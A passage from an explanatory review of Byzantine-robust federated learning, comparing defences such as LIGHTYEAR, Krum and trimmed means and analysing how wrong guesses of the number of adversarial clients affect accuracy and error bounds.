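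On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from five hospitals, this check worked better than Krum and BALANCE, which compare parameters. The table shows accuracy when faulty clients added noise to their models. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Faulty clients out of five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 80.2% | 77.5% | 74.0% | 70.1% |
| BALANCE | 50.2% | 51.5% | 57.5% | 62.3% |
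| LIGHTYEAR | 89.5% | 90.6% | 85.9% | 77.7% |

In another test, on FEMNIST, each faulty client switched at random between noise, sign flipping and random weights. LIGHTYEAR still scored 84% with seven of eight clients faulty.

Konstantin and colleagues set the threshold of 0.6 after examining scores from honest and faulty clients in all their tests. Honest clients on Camelyon17 had the lowest scores, so the same threshold could exclude useful partners on more heterogeneous data.

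The score can also miss changes to a model's last layer. It measures how the model's outputs respond to changes in that layer's weights. If the outputs are raw class scores, this response depends only on the features that enter the layer, not on its weights. An adversary could swap the weights for two classes in an honest model, so that the model confuses them, without changing its agreement score. The recipient would then average the swapped weights into its own model. A check on labelled examples could catch this, but Konstantin and colleagues avoided relying on accuracy because the models are still training when clients compare them. None of the faults they tested exploits this weakness.

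The method also needs more communication. With eight clients, each round takes 56 model transfers, compared with 16 through a server.

### Estimating how far to trust the server

The method in *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* sets a collaboration level from the data. Attackers can shift a group's median only by placing false values near the group, so the server counts any values beyond the expected group size as false. If it expects 100 values and finds 150, it estimates 0.5 false values for each honest one.

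From this ratio, the client works out the largest squared error *g*² that the attackers could have caused in the server's estimate. Its own single value has an expected squared error of 1, so it gives the server's estimate a weight of

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+g^2}.$$

The table applies this rule to a median, leaving out a small correction that the method makes for off-centre groups.

| False values per honest value | Largest squared error of the median | Weight on the server's estimate |
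|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.27 |

Clients in an attacked group therefore rely less on the server, while other clients still collaborate almost fully. The spread between groups doesn't appear in the formula because each client uses only the nearest group.

The server still needs to know the number of groups and the overall share of adversaries to calculate the expected group size. Suppose 10,000 honest clients form 100 groups and there are 1,000 adversaries. A server that assumes no adversaries expects 110 honest values per group instead of 100. If attackers add 50 false values to one group, that group's clients use a weight of 0.82 instead of 0.69.

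Unequal groups cause a larger error. A group of 50 honest clients and 50 attackers has the expected 100 values, so its clients would trust the server's estimate almost completely. An honest group of 150 looks as if a third of its values were false. The study contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such errors would matter on real data.

### What if the defence assumes the wrong number of adversaries?

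Most robust rules need an estimate $\hat f$ of *f* before training starts. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analysed both overestimates and underestimates of *f*.

If $\hat f$ is too low, the damage can be unlimited. Suppose five honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and two adversaries send −1,000. A trimmed mean with $\hat f$ = 1 drops one −1,000 and the 5, and the average of the rest is −198. With $\hat f$ = 2, it returns 2, close to the honest average of 3.

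If $\hat f$ is too high, the rule remains safe but discards more honest information. Chen, Zhang and Huang proved that its robustness coefficient must satisfy

$$\kappa \ge \frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

A federation of 20 honest clients shows why. Suppose eleven send 0 and nine send 1. A rule that tolerates nine adversaries has to return 0, because the nine clients that sent 1 might all be adversaries. But the honest average is 0.45, so the squared error is 0.2025. The variance of the updates is 0.2475, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 9/11, which equals the limit in the formula. The next table gives this limit for other cases with 20 clients.

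| True number of adversaries | $\hat f$ = 2 | $\hat f$ = 5 | $\hat f$ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| 5 | No guarantee | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 9 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 4.5 |

For mean estimation in a large federation, suppose 10% of clients are adversarial but the rule allows for 45%. In the default setting, the client's error bound rises from 3.9 to 7.1, even with the best λ for each case. This is still well below the 11.25 of local training, so a cautious guess is safer than an optimistic one. These figures use the lowest κ that any rule could have. The best guarantee that Chen, Zhang and Huang prove, for mixing followed by Krum, is up to 84 times larger, so caution could raise the error bound by more than this.

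*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) used a trimmed mean with a 30% trim threshold and raised the share of adversaries from 0 to 35%. Accuracy stayed near its attack-free level up to a share of about 20%, then declined, and the defence failed near 30%. The paper recommends setting the threshold above the largest expected share of adversaries.

Allowing for too many adversaries is especially harmful when clients exchange models only with their neighbours in a fixed network. If 6 of 30 clients are adversarial and each client has 10 neighbours, about two of the 10 will be adversarial on average. But attackers that can choose their positions could all be neighbours of the same client, so every client has to allow for six. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) finds that this worst-case assumption "tremendously reduces the performance",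 because honest clients then have to clip many more of their neighbours' models.

Some comparisons hide the problem by giving the defence the correct number of malicious clients. Li and colleagues assumed that the server knew how many malicious devices to expect in each round when they tested Krum and several other defences. *FedSV* (2025) tested one version of Multi-Krum that was given the exact number of malicious clients and another that assumed half were malicious. The first version had high accuracy until about half the clients were malicious, but *FedSV* calls such knowledge unrealistic.

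In very small federations, $\hat f$ can take only a few values, and with four clients it can only be 0 or 1. The trimmed mean with $\hat f$ = 1 is then the same as the median, because both average the two middle values. Allowing for one adversary also means κ is at least 1/3, even if all four clients are honest. Krum's guarantee requires at least 2$\hat f$ + 3 clients, or five for one adversary. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* therefore treats its test of Krum with two attackers among four operators as a stress test, outside any guarantee.
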